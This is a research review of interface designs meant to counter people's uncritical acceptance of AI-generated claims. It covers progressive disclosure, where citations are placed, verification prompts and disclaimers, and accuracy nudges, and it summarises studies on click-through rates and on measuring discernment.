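# Progressive disclosure and verification prompts as safeguards against uncritical acceptance of AI-generated claims

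## Why people accept AI claims unchecked, and how researchers measure it

Progressive disclosure and verification prompts are interface designs meant to get people to check AI-generated claims before believing them. Progressive disclosure means showing some information first and the rest when the user requests it or reaches a later step. A verification prompt is a message or visual marker meant to get the user to check a claim without blocking access to it. Stricter designs withhold the AI's answer until the user has made a guess, waited or worked with the sources. Many of these designs rely on friction, which is deliberate effort, delay or interruption. They address people's tendency to accept the output of chatbots and AI search tools without checking it. These tools run on large language models (LLMs), which write fluently but sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that sound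 right.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. In the version with a wrong answer, the chatbot named BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in a short reply with links to web pages. The links worked because the researchers had regenerated the answer until it had no dead links. But no firm had made such a commitment, so the correct choice among the four options was "None".

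To notice the error, a user would have to open the links, find the relevant passage in each, and check whether it described a $5 billion fund for India set up by an investment firm in 2025. The researchers found that many pages met only some of these conditions, such as pages about a 2025 investment by a company that was not an investment firm. A user who skimmed such a page could mistake it for confirmation. A user who found no support in the links would still not have the right answer, because another firm might have set up the fund. They would have to search again until they were willing to conclude that the fund did not exist. Users could instead skip these checks and move on after ten seconds, when the button for the next question became active.

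### Why people skip the check

Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations for why people accept AI claims without checking them, but they disagree on whether skipping the check is a lapse or a reasonable choice.

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. Psychologists studied it in pilots using cockpit automation long before chatbots existed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list it alongside complacency and cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool) and stress that people usually rely too much on a system without meaning to give up responsibility. The user assumes that the machine has already done the checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found this assumption in interviews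 with eight American users of AI tools. One said a high-confidence label would mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Another said a link makes it seem as if the chatbot had done research.

So a link can weaken the urge to check, even though it is meant to make checking possible. It is also a poor sign of accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots instructed to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited at least one web address in 97.8% of its responses and ranked fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often, in 84.7% of responses, and ranked third, at 93.7%. Across all six, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though with only six systems a correlation would have to be very strong to reach significance.

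A second explanation draws on the difference between quick, intuitive judgement and slow deliberation. Quick judgement goes by whether a statement sounds right, and LLM output nearly always does. For example, a claim that BlackRock has launched a $5 billion fund sounds right because BlackRock is the sort of firm that would do so. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in German-speaking countries. About two thirds of those who used LLMs said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% said they had recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. A survey of this kind cannot count the hallucinations that respondents failed to notice because they sounded plausible.

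A second manipulation in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives better evidence that quick judgement plays a role. Half the participants saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" This style has no bearing on whether an answer is true, yet when the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it. It had no detectable effect on whether they looked anything up. This is one experiment, and the effect was only moderately significant (p = 0.03). People also differ in how readily they stop to think. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which overreliance was more common among people with a low need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

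Anchoring occurs when a first piece of information pulls later judgements towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. An AI answer is a more persuasive anchor than a wheel because it could plausibly be true. Someone who has just read "BlackRock" in an AI answer may well search for BlackRock and India, find pages about the firm's Indian business, and take them as support for the answer.

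Yazan and colleagues cite a comparison of product research tools in which LLM users tended to accept the model's first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. Their own results are also compatible with anchoring. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who visited more ordinary web pages were no more likely to end up with the right answer. This could also be because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results as each wrong answer, so a diligent searcher would often meet the same mistake again. No group answered the questions without a chatbot's reply on the screen, so the study can't isolate the effect of anchoring.

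The last account treats not checking as a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which reliance depends on how likely the user thinks the system is to be right, how likely the user is to be right alone, and what is at stake. Applied to the choice of whether to check an answer, the idea fits in one line. Checking is worth it when

q × s × L > c

where q is the chance, in the user's eyes, that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that a check would expose the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check in time and effort. Suppose a user thinks that one answer in twenty is wrong, expects to catch four errors in five, and would lose £20 by acting on a false one. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £20 = £0.80. To someone who values an hour at £12.50, that justifies just under four minutes. If the user thinks that only one answer in a hundred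 is wrong, it justifies 46 seconds.

On this account, a person who skips the check may be reasoning perfectly well, and better AI makes skipping more sensible. It may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Yazan and colleagues had planned to build their whole test from questions on which earlier chatbots had failed, but found that current models got most of them right. They wrote five new questions instead, on topics where sources conflict and small details matter. In the terms of the formula, q falls as models improve, while c rises for the errors that are left. (Some designs work on c directly, by making a check cheaper.)

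Some users say they decide how much to trust or check AI according to the stakes. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of users described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation, and one said of information where mistakes are acceptable, "I trust the information 100%". Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025, and 38.9% named an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking. One of their interviewees admitted to skipping sources when in a rush. However, survey respondents were on average neutral about whether fact-checking AI takes too much time, scoring it 2.92 on a five-point scale, so people do not seem to consciously resent the effort.

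Recorded behaviour fits this explanation less well. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour plus an accuracy reward of £0.10 per question. At that hourly rate, £0.10 is the pay for about 29 seconds, hardly enough time to read one article. Even so, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, while 63 did so on none. In the researchers' statistical model, almost all the variation in checking was between people and practically none was between questions. Low trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. Participants checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was actually wrong made no difference.

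This suggests that many people decide to check always or never, instead of weighing each claim. The stakes were low throughout the experiment, so it could not show whether the people who never checked would have done so for a medical or financial decision. More participants opened web pages on every question than on none, which is evidence against the view that everybody defers to machines. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot also tended to reject its answer, even when it was right.

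### How often people open the sources

The fullest published log data on AI search summaries come from Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% for pages without a summary, and ended their browsing session after 26% of visits, compared with 16%. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, so a lack of sources does not explain the 1%.

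The method has some weaknesses. The team repeated each search in April to see whether a summary appeared, so some people may have seen a different page in March. The team recorded only the first three cited links and inferred clicks from the next address a person visited. The comparison between pages with and without summaries is also observational. Google shows summaries for certain kinds of query, and those queries may need fewer clicks anyway. The difference remained after the team controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits.

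A field experiment has since shown that AI summaries cause people to click through to outside sites less often. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, and over 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure. Among searches that would normally show a summary, 72% ended without a click to any outside site when the summary appeared, compared with 54% when the extension removed it. In a later account of the experiment, with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that citations inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. This is roughly compatible with Pew's 1%, which is a share of visits rather than clicks. In Pew's data, cited sources received about one in nine of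 the clicks from pages with a summary.

The evidence for chatbots is thinner. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used desktop records from the measurement company Comscore for October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, and 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months. The 5.4% figure is not a rate of clicking on citations, because many of the sessions involved no web search and so had no sources to open. It is also not directly comparable with the Google figure, which counts queries rather than sessions. The ChatGPT rate reached 13.6% when the surrounding browsing was on developer sites and 12.9% when it was academic. It was among the lowest around reference sites, where one might have expected fact-checking.

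In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked twelve undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and judge whether each answer was accurate. Yet the rates of hovering over a reference or clicking on one stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with low-quality references.

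People describe their own behavior differently. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often click the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. The institute's Digital News Report for 2026 asked about chatbots, and according to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use them for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The 4% figure that The Decoder reported from the same research is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not get news from chatbots. In Britain, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites an Ipsos study in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. In Warren and colleagues' American survey of 1,000 people, 94.7% said they verify chatbot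 answers sometimes but not always, 3.9% said never, and 1.4% said always.

The surveys and the click logs give very different results, as a rough calculation shows. If a third of people clicked on just half of the AI summaries they saw, and everyone else clicked on none, the overall rate would be about 17% of visits. Pew's logs show 1%. The surveys covered other countries and slightly later months, and frequent searchers count for more in logs than in a poll, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Reuters Institute warns that self-reports may differ from behaviour. People probably remember the times they checked better than the many times they did not, and saying that they check makes them look more responsible.

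Clicks on citations are an imperfect measure of checking, though. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. The people who checked went elsewhere, usually to a search engine, which a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot made easy. In the American survey, too, looking up additional information online was among the most common methods of verification, along with reviewing the AI's own sources. People may also compare an answer with what they already know, which logs don't record. Clicks can also overstate checking, because people open links for reasons unrelated to doubt. The logs therefore show that people very rarely inspect the evidence an AI offers for its claims, but it is less certain how often they verify claims by any means.

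### Telling discernment from distrust

Researchers compare what users accept with what is true, because how often people check is a weak indicator of whether they end up believing the right things. Overreliance means accepting an AI's claim or advice when it is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. Underreliance means rejecting a claim or advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. All three terms describe behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues separate them from trust, which is an attitude, because people may rely on a system they do not much trust, for instance to save time.

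Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It differs from a general tendency to accept or reject claims, and an invented example shows why this matters. Three interfaces present the same 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false.

| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 | 74 |
| False claims accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
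| Correct judgements (of 100) | 82 | 76 | 86 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% | 7.5% |
| d′ (discernment) | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.69 |

Suppose A is an ordinary chatbot and B adds a stern warning to every answer. If a study reported only overreliance, B would look like a success, because the rate falls from 70% to 40%. But B's users also reject 16 true claims, while A's reject four. The warning has made them more suspicious of everything but no better at identifying false claims. Interface C reduces overreliance by the same amount, and its users reject only two more true claims than A's.

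The last row of the table puts a number on this. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory supposes that every claim leaves an impression of credibility. True claims leave a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the user accepts whatever lies above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

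d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 40% becomes −0.25. This gives a d′ of 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12 for A, 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 for B, and 1.44 + 0.25 = 1.69 for C. A user who raises the threshold accepts fewer claims, both true and false, but d′ doesn't change. The difference between A and B is almost entirely a shift in threshold. Users of C also have a somewhat higher threshold than users of A, but they are better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

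The simpler alternative, counting correct judgements, gives results that depend on the share of claims that are false. Somebody who accepted all 100 claims without reading them would get 80 right, more than B's users. If half the claims were false and the rates of acceptance stayed the same, A's users would be right 62.5% of the time and B's 70%, reversing their ranking. The two groups would score the same if a third of the claims were false. Researchers often make the AI wrong much more often than it is in ordinary use; in the study by Yazan and colleagues, it was wrong half the time. A design that only makes users more distrustful can look helpful under those conditions but do harm in daily life.

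Distrust can still be useful. Compared with A, interface B prevents six false beliefs but also prevents twelve true ones. This is worthwhile when a false belief does more than twice as much harm as a missed truth, as it might in a hospital. The d′ values show that B gives up true beliefs in order to prevent false ones, while C prevents just as many false beliefs and loses far fewer true ones.

Estimating d′ precisely takes many participants or many claims. If the figures for A and C came from one person each, both values of d′ would have a standard error of more than a third of a point, and the gap between them would be barely larger than its own standard error. When each person judges only a few claims, someone will accept all the true ones, and because z of 100% is infinite, analysts have to pool people or adjust the counts. The claims also have to be clearly true or false. Ibrahim and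 colleagues point out that LLM answers are often partly correct or a matter of opinion, and neither overreliance nor d′ has an obvious definition for such answers.

Yazan and colleagues did not report d′, but their results show the same contrast in real data. People with more trust in chatbots agreed more with both correct and wrong answers. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot agreed less with both, by similar amounts. The warm style raised agreement with both by nearly the same amount, although the effect for correct answers fell just short of significance. All of these effects resemble the move from A to B, in one direction or the other. Consulting a second AI source was more like interface C, because participants who did so agreed more when the chatbot was right but no more when it was wrong. But participants chose whether to consult one, so those who did may simply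 have been better at the task to begin with.

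## Progressive disclosure and the order in which claims and sources appear

Interface designers developed progressive disclosure to spare people complexity, not to make them check facts. An early example was the Star, an office computer that Xerox introduced in 1981. In *The Xerox Star* (1989), several of the computer's designers recall planning for occasional users who were "not at all interested in computers". The machine therefore kept most details out of sight. A property sheet, the panel that listed an object's settings, appeared only on request, because people usually needed to see just the style they had assigned. Even then, some settings stayed hidden until the user asked for them, according to a caption in *The Xerox Star*. Apple's requirements for the Lisa, another early office computer, called a similar idea "gradual learning" and specified that the "more sophisticated features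 will be unobtrusive until they are needed" (quoted in Perkins, *Inventing the Lisa User Interface*, 1997).

In 1984, two IBM researchers, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers, published evidence that this kind of simplicity helps novices. They took a commercial word processor and disabled the functions that beginners rarely need but often stumble into. *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* reports that people learned more efficiently with the restricted version, whether they learned by doing or from a book. *Progressive Disclosure*, a 2026 article by the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, describes a companion paper in which beginners with the restricted version learned to type a letter faster and did better on a comprehension test. The comparison group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the restricted version made impossible.

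Nielsen treats this as the classic evidence for progressive disclosure, but it is only a loose match. Users of the restricted word processor could not ask for the missing functions, so the experiments tested blocking rather than disclosure on request. They also measured how quickly people learned a program. Nielsen also explains the benefit of hiding features with Hick's law, under which the time needed to choose among n equally likely options grows with log₂(n + 1). Cutting a menu from 30 options to 3 reduces that quantity from about 5 to 2. This is a good reason to shorten menus, but deciding whether to believe a sentence is a different task from choosing a menu option.

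### Explanations in stages

Springer and Whittaker (2018) extended the idea from software features to explanations of algorithms in *Progressive Disclosure*. They built the E-meter, a web page that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Both used the same simple model, which added up weights for 600 words. Its ratings differed from people's own ratings of their mood by an average of about 16 points out of 100.

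Before trying the E-meter, the 74 participants expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. After using both versions, 37 preferred the coloured one and 37 preferred the gauge. Some found the colours distracting. Others preferred the gauge because the colours had exposed mistakes. For example, one participant had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the coloured version marked as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge thought it considered the context of the whole text, which neither version did.

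In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed twelve students. Half of them saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One participant wanted to press it again for a further explanation, but there wasn't one. The researchers proposed, but did not test, explaining such ratings in stages. The user would see the rating first, then a sentence about how the system works, then the few words that mattered most, then the remaining words, and finally details of the data or the model. Each stage would appear only on request. In a later journal version with two more studies, Springer and Whittaker found that people were more likely to consult explanations while they were still working out how the system operated.

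Springer and Whittaker also suggested that users may benefit from a simplified first view that hides possible errors, because it helps them form workable rules of thumb. That is reasonable for a system like the E-meter, whose mistakes had no consequences. But a visible error is useful to someone who has to decide whether to believe an output. The participant who noticed "isolated" learned something true about the system that the gauge would have hidden. Details can also cause unwarranted doubt, though. Several students thought the E-meter was wrong to treat "I" as a slightly negative word, although psychologists have linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. So the detailed view could cause underreliance as well as prevent overreliance, and the study did not measure either.

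Later experiments have found little effect from progressive disclosure itself. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people short or detailed explanations of the data used to train an AI system, with and without progressive disclosure. Detailed explanations increased mental effort, but participants preferred them. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that effort, though participants felt they had learned more with it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in effort.

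### Claims first or sources first

Progressive disclosure can present an AI answer in two orders. Usually, the claim appears first, and the user clicks, taps or hovers to see the sources. In the reverse order, the user sees the sources, or passages from them, first, and the claim appears when the user asks for it or moves to the next step. Some designs enforce this order by withholding the claim until the user has done something with the sources.

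The false answer about a $5 billion fund for India illustrates the difference. A user who sees the claim first reads "BlackRock" and sees some links. If the sources came first, the same user might see a passage about a large investment by a company that is not an investment firm and another about BlackRock's existing business in India, neither of which describes the fund. When the chatbot then named BlackRock, the user would have a reason to ask where the name came from.

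Putting sources behind a click makes checking only slightly harder, but the bigger problem is probably that it gives users less reason to check. A visible source can raise doubts, for instance if its title refers to a different company or an earlier year. When sources are hidden, users don't see such mismatches, so the list mostly helps people who were already suspicious. Those who open it have already read the claim, which may anchor how they read the sources.

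The usual rule for deciding what to hide makes the problem worse. Nielsen advises designers to keep frequently used features on the first screen and put the rest behind a labelled control. Designers following that rule would hide sources, because people in the Pew data clicked a link cited in Google's AI summaries on only about 1% of visits. But people may rarely open sources because it takes effort, and something people seldom use can still be important, like a fire extinguisher.

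Nielsen's second rule is never to hide information critical to a decision, such as prices and risks. Yet he also recommends that an AI answer begin with a one-paragraph verdict and keep its reasoning, sources and margin of error behind controls. These recommendations are compatible only if users can safely act on the verdict without the rest. He writes, "A hidden convenience costs a click; a hidden alarm costs an incident." A source is a convenience when the answer is right, but users may need it to notice the error when the answer is wrong, and a designer cannot know in advance which it will be.

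There is still a good case for putting the claim first. Most answers to ordinary questions are right, so reading sources before each one would waste a lot of time. Sources can also be wrong or mislead someone who skims them. Showing sources first makes most sense when errors would have serious consequences and the relevant passages are short.

Not every design that reveals an answer gradually fits one of these two orders. A collapsed source list clearly does, since the claim is visible and the sources appear on request. So does a hover card, a small panel that identifies a source when the user moves the mouse over its citation. An expandable AI summary, which shows a few lines and a "Show more" button, is also progressive disclosure, but the button may only reveal more of the AI's own text. If the sources stay visible beside the first lines, the user can check them without expanding the summary,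 though a hidden caveat may matter as much as a hidden source.

A step-by-step answer is the hardest case to classify. If the steps appear one after another, this is not progressive disclosure, because the user has not asked for anything or reached a new stage. It becomes progressive disclosure if the user has to press a button to see the next step, or if the reasoning is hidden behind a "Show thinking" control. Even then, the steps are further claims by the same model, not sources, so a user who reads them before the conclusion has still seen no outside evidence.

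Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people less critical. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could not check the solutions. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In signal detection terms, this looks like a lower threshold for acceptance rather than better discernment. *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 559 people solved ten problems in the style of a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw its full reasoning first, and some saw a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. The summary increased trust and made the interaction more pleasant, but people who saw it performed no better than those who saw only the answer.

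Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a chatbot's answers to factual questions and varied how the reasoning appeared. Participants accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning was visible at once, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when it was behind a show/hide button. These differences were not significant, but with only 22 or 23 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Flaws in the reasoning did lower acceptance, from 94% to 86%. In the paper's printed example, however, the answer is correct in both versions (Miami is not on the West Coast), although the flawed reasoning places Miami in California. If the other questions worked the same way, people who rejected an answer because they noticed a flaw were rejecting a correct answer.

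### Four ways to show the same sources

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how the display of sources affects what people do with them. He and Liu asked 372 Americans to write a short essay on one of three policy questions, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Participants could question a chatbot that searched the web and cited its sources. The chatbot took up three quarters of the screen, and a text editor the rest.

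Everyone could see numbered citation badges in the chatbot's text and click on them to open the source. The four groups differed in how they saw the source's details, meaning its title, website and a short extract:

- **Collapsible list:** the details stayed behind a "Used Sources" button above each answer.
- **Hover card:** the details of one source appeared when the user moved the mouse over its badge.
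- **Footer:** the details of all sources appeared below each answer.
- **Aligned sidebar:** the details appeared beside the answer, level with the sentences that cited them, and moved as the user scrolled.

The first two are forms of progressive disclosure with the claim first. The other two show everything from the start, so the experiment compares hiding the details with not hiding them. It does not test showing the details before the claim, because the AI's text is always visible.

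The participants were not left to decide for themselves whether sources mattered. Each had to watch a video on how to access and verify them, hold at least four rounds of conversation, write at least 50 words and cite at least four different sources. These figures are averages per participant, except that the openings per round come from dividing one average by another:

| | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
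|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the mouse rested on source details | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times they opened a source to read it | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Openings per round of conversation | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Total time reading sources | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |

The group with the least visible sources, which were in a collapsible list, spent the most total time reading them. He and Liu suggest that deliberately opening something commits people to reading it. They also write that collapsible-list users read more deeply, but the paper's averages do not support this. These users opened more sources, but dividing total reading time by the number of openings gives about 15 seconds per opening for them and 18 to 20 seconds for the other designs.

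A less favorable explanation is that collapsible-list users had to open a source to find out what it was. Hover-card users could see the title and an extract without leaving the answer, and many apparently found that sufficient. Collapsible-list users could either click the "Used Sources" button and look for the right entry or click the badge in the text. They clicked badges four times on average, compared with about once in the other groups, and some of these clicks may have been to identify a source rather than to check a claim.

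In every group, people opened less than one source per round on average, even though they had to cite four sources and the chatbot typically gave more than five citations per round. People in the collapsible group spent an average of 69 seconds reading, about 5% of the median 23-minute session. The standard deviation was 136 seconds, about twice the average, so a few diligent readers probably account for much of the group's total reading time.

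Showing the details did get people to look at sources more while writing, if mouse movements are a good guide. Right after writing something, sidebar users' next recorded action was hovering over a source 52% of the time, compared with 32% for collapsible users. But source cards in a sidebar cover a large area, so some of these hovers may have been the mouse passing over a card on its way to something else.

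### What the sidebar did to the essays

He and Liu also wanted to know whether the layout affected critical thinking. A language model, GPT-5.1, scored each essay on six skills, including combining several sources, weighing evidence and avoiding logical fallacies. The researchers relied on earlier work in which such scoring was about as reliable as that of human experts. Their main finding is that the benefit of the sidebar depended on how many citations the chatbot gave. For the overall score, the estimated difference between the sidebar and the collapsible list was

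sidebar score − collapsible score = −0.36 + 0.02 × (number of citations)

with other characteristics of the participants held constant. The −0.36 is often described as the effect of the sidebar, but it is the estimated difference for someone who saw no citations at all. With 10 citations, the sidebar is still behind by 0.16. The two designs are equal at 18, and with 30 citations the sidebar is ahead by 0.24. Because the published numbers are rounded, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 14 to 24.

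Sidebar users saw an average of about 27 citations over the whole session. If the formula counts all of these, the typical user was in the range where the sidebar was slightly better. Scores in the sidebar group rose only slightly as citations increased, by about 0.01 for each additional citation. In the collapsible group, they fell by about the same amount, though this trend was not statistically significant. Much of the sidebar's growing advantage therefore came from the decline in the collapsible group.

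He and Liu think the sidebar serves as an external memory. It saves readers from having to remember which of many sources supported what, but splits their attention for little benefit when there are only a few. This explanation is plausible, and the pattern was clearest for skills where one might expect it, such as combining sources and relying on facts rather than opinions. But it also appeared for avoiding logical fallacies, where the connection with memory is less obvious.

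These results call for caution, partly because the researchers did not assign the number of citations each person saw. That number depended partly on what people asked and how long they kept going, so people who saw many citations may have differed from those who saw few in ways the statistical controls missed. According to the abstract, the sidebar did better than the other designs as citations increased, but the published estimates compare each design only with the collapsible list. In that comparison, hover cards also became more helpful as citations increased. Their estimated gain on a combined score for using sources was 0.02 per citation, the same as the sidebar's, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

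The scores also measure how an essay reads, not whether its claims are true. Someone could write a well-organised essay from four sources without noticing that the chatbot had misdescribed one of them. The essays averaged only about 120 words, and the requirement to cite four sources probably made people mention evidence they would otherwise have left out. The experiment included no planted errors and its questions were matters of opinion, so it cannot show whether any of the designs improved discernment.

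Ratings of the chatbot's transparency and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups using different designs. Sidebar users found the sources less useful when there were few of them, and hover cards became more tiring relative to the collapsible list as the number of citations increased. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can add friction without losing users' trust. However, a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect, and a sidebar adds very little friction. Liang, Yang and Sun (2026), in *How Should Generative AI Cite Sources?*, found that a source list and in-text citations each made an AI seem more transparent, but that combining them added little. Users' view of an AI may depend more on whether its answers have sources than on how the interface arranges them.

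An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), gives some idea of how much the compulsory citations mattered. It tested the same four layouts, plus one without sources, on 394 people who also wrote essays with a chatbot but did not have to cite anything. Collapsible users clicked on a source an average of 0.85 times during the session, and hover-card users 0.32 times. The order of the designs was similar to that in the later experiment, with collapsible users clicking the most and hover-card users the least, but the corresponding groups in the later experiment opened sources about four to five times as often. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the instructional video, but the task's requirements seem able to affect reading at least as much as the layout does.

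In the earlier experiment, He and Liu also found that people who used the sidebar shifted more towards agreeing with the policy in question than people who saw no sources. They concluded that a persistent display of citations may make an answer more persuasive. If so, visible sources could increase acceptance without any additional checking. But the estimate of this effect, 1.89, again applies to a person who saw no citations, and it shrinks by 0.06 with each citation. If participants saw about 26 citations, as in the later experiment, the estimate would fall to about 0.3. The shrinkage was not statistically significant, so the true effect at that number of citations could be larger or absent.

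## Prompts and markers that ask users to verify

A verification prompt is a request to check a claim that leaves the claim in full view. Visible sources make checking possible but don't include such a request. Designers use four main kinds of prompt, which differ in how much users can learn from them about the claim.

The most familiar prompt to verify is the standing disclaimer, a line of small print that stays on the screen whatever the user asks. According to the blog post *AI Disclaimers* (2024), ChatGPT's disclaimer in June 2024 read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's was almost the same, and Gemini's warned that it "may display inaccurate info, including about people, so double-check its responses". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) still describes such warnings as ubiquitous on the major platforms. Users learn from a disclaimer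 that the system sometimes makes mistakes, but not whether a particular answer contains one, because the same line appears under right and wrong answers.

Reminders to verify can appear inside the conversation, when they are relevant. After a lawyer submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented in 2023, many people replied that the lawyer should have read the disclaimer, which then read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called this warning clearly inadequate and argued for tips within the chat. Two months later, Willison noticed that Claude had begun to show some. A tip shown when someone asks for case law could warn that chatbots invent citations, so the user would learn which requests are risky.

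Unlike a general prompt to verify, a marker on a doubtful claim gives the user information about that particular claim. In the false answer about a $5 billion fund for India, the marker might be a red line under "BlackRock". Because a marker is specific in this way, it can be wrong about a claim, which a general prompt cannot.

The last kind is a question, such as "Have you checked this source?" It contains no information about the claim, but it invites the user to form a judgement. If the interface withholds the AI's answer until the user responds, the question also acts as a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement.

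A disclaimer can only make users more suspicious of all claims, whereas a good marker makes them more suspicious of just the false ones. A page in Microsoft's design guidance, *Google Gemini*, presents Gemini's disclaimer as a way to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users.

### Accuracy prompts on social media

The closest forerunner of these designs is the accuracy prompt, which psychologists developed to stop people from sharing false news. People are often good at telling true headlines from false ones when asked, but they may not think about accuracy when deciding what to share. In a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, some participants first saw a headline unrelated to COVID-19 and answered the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" Everyone then rated how likely they would be to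 share each of 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. Answering the question first nearly tripled the difference between how likely participants said they were to share true headlines and false ones.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments that their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Some prompts asked people to rate a headline, while others gave tips for spotting false news or said that most people value accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw no prompt rated their willingness to share false headlines at 0.341 on average, and true ones at 0.396. Among people who saw a prompt, the averages were 0.309 and 0.404.

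The prompts widened the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines by a pooled estimate of 0.038, or 72% of its original size. The percentage is large because the gap was small to begin with. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10%, while willingness to share true ones did not change significantly, so the prompts did not just make people reluctant to share anything. Combining several prompts seemed to work about twice as well as asking people to rate one headline.

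Other researchers have disputed how large and how general the effect is. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the 2020 experiment with 701 people and found no effect (p = 0.67). They then added participants, as their protocol required, and with 1,583 people in all found an effect about half the size of the original (p = 0.017, uncorrected for testing twice). They also point out that Pennycook and colleagues had predicted less sharing of false headlines, but the published result came from more sharing of true ones. In the replication, sharing of false headlines fell.

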